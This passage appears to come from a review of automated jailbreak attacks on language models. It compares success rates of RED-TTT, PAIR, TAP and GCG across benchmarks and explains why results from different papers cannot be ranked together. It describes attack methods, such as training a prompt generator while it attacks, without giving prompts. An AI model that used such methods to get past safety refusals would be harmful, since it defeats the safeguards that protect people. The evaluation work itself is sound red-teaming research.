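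Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RED-TTT*, come close to matching budgets. Their attack updates a prompt generator's weights while it attacks a single request, as VERA does. Each method could make 120 attempts on each HarmBench request. The control, which they call Best-of-N, used the same generator without updating it, so the comparison isolates the effect of the updates. Averaged over three ways of generating prompts, the success rates were:

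| Target | PAIR | TAP | Same generator, no updates | RED-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 13.0% | 8.5% | 63.5% | 76.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9.7% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 14.0% | 24.5% | 70.2% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.3% | 20.7% | 47.2% | 63.7% |

RED-TTT did better than its control for every target and every way of generating prompts. Both made the same number of attempts, but RED-TTT used more computation because it also had to train the generator. HarmBench's classifier contributed to both the training reward and the final verdict, so some of the gain may come from exploiting its errors. PAIR and TAP did surprisingly badly, much worse than simply drawing 120 prompts from the same 7-billion-parameter model. Mehrotra and colleagues had reported a 90% success rate for TAP on GPT-4 with a different attacker model, judge and set of requests.

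### Independent tests and rankings across papers

Outside researchers do not seem to have published a ranking of the main distribution-guided attacks under one protocol in 2026, although one may exist. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes REINFORCE-GCG, but it shares authors with that attack and tests judges instead of ranking attacks. Hu and colleagues tested their own method. Most of the other evidence comes from researchers who ran competing attacks as baselines and had more reason to tune their own.

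There is also little evidence on recent large or closed models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a 2026 model, and Li and colleagues transferred GCG suffixes to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, but there appear to be no published tests of the main distribution-guided attacks on the largest closed models of 2026. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives two practical reasons for leaving out closed models: companies change or withdraw them without notice, so others can't repeat the test, and they often suspend accounts that send many harmful requests.

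Readers can't fill this gap by collecting success rates from different papers. Four papers tested the same attack, GCG, on the same model, Llama 2 7B:

| Test | Requests | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | A judge model's verdict | 13% |
| Geisler and colleagues | 200 from HarmBench | HarmBench's verdict on one greedy reply | 32% |
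| Zou and colleagues | 100 from AdvBench | No refusal phrase in the reply | 56% |
| Beyer and colleagues | 100 from HarmBench | A harmful reply at any of 250 steps | 91% |

A new attack that succeeded on 60% of requests would look far better than GCG when compared with the first result and far worse when compared with the last. Results from the four tests can't simply be converted into one another, because the tests differ in several ways and each difference affects some attacks more than others. For example, counting every step helps a search whose prompts keep changing but makes little difference to one that soon settles on a single prompt. Comparisons within one paper are more informative, provided the attacks had similar budgets. Ranking attacks from different papers would require rerunning them all under the same conditions and reporting success at several budgets, since the order can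 change within the first 15 attempts.
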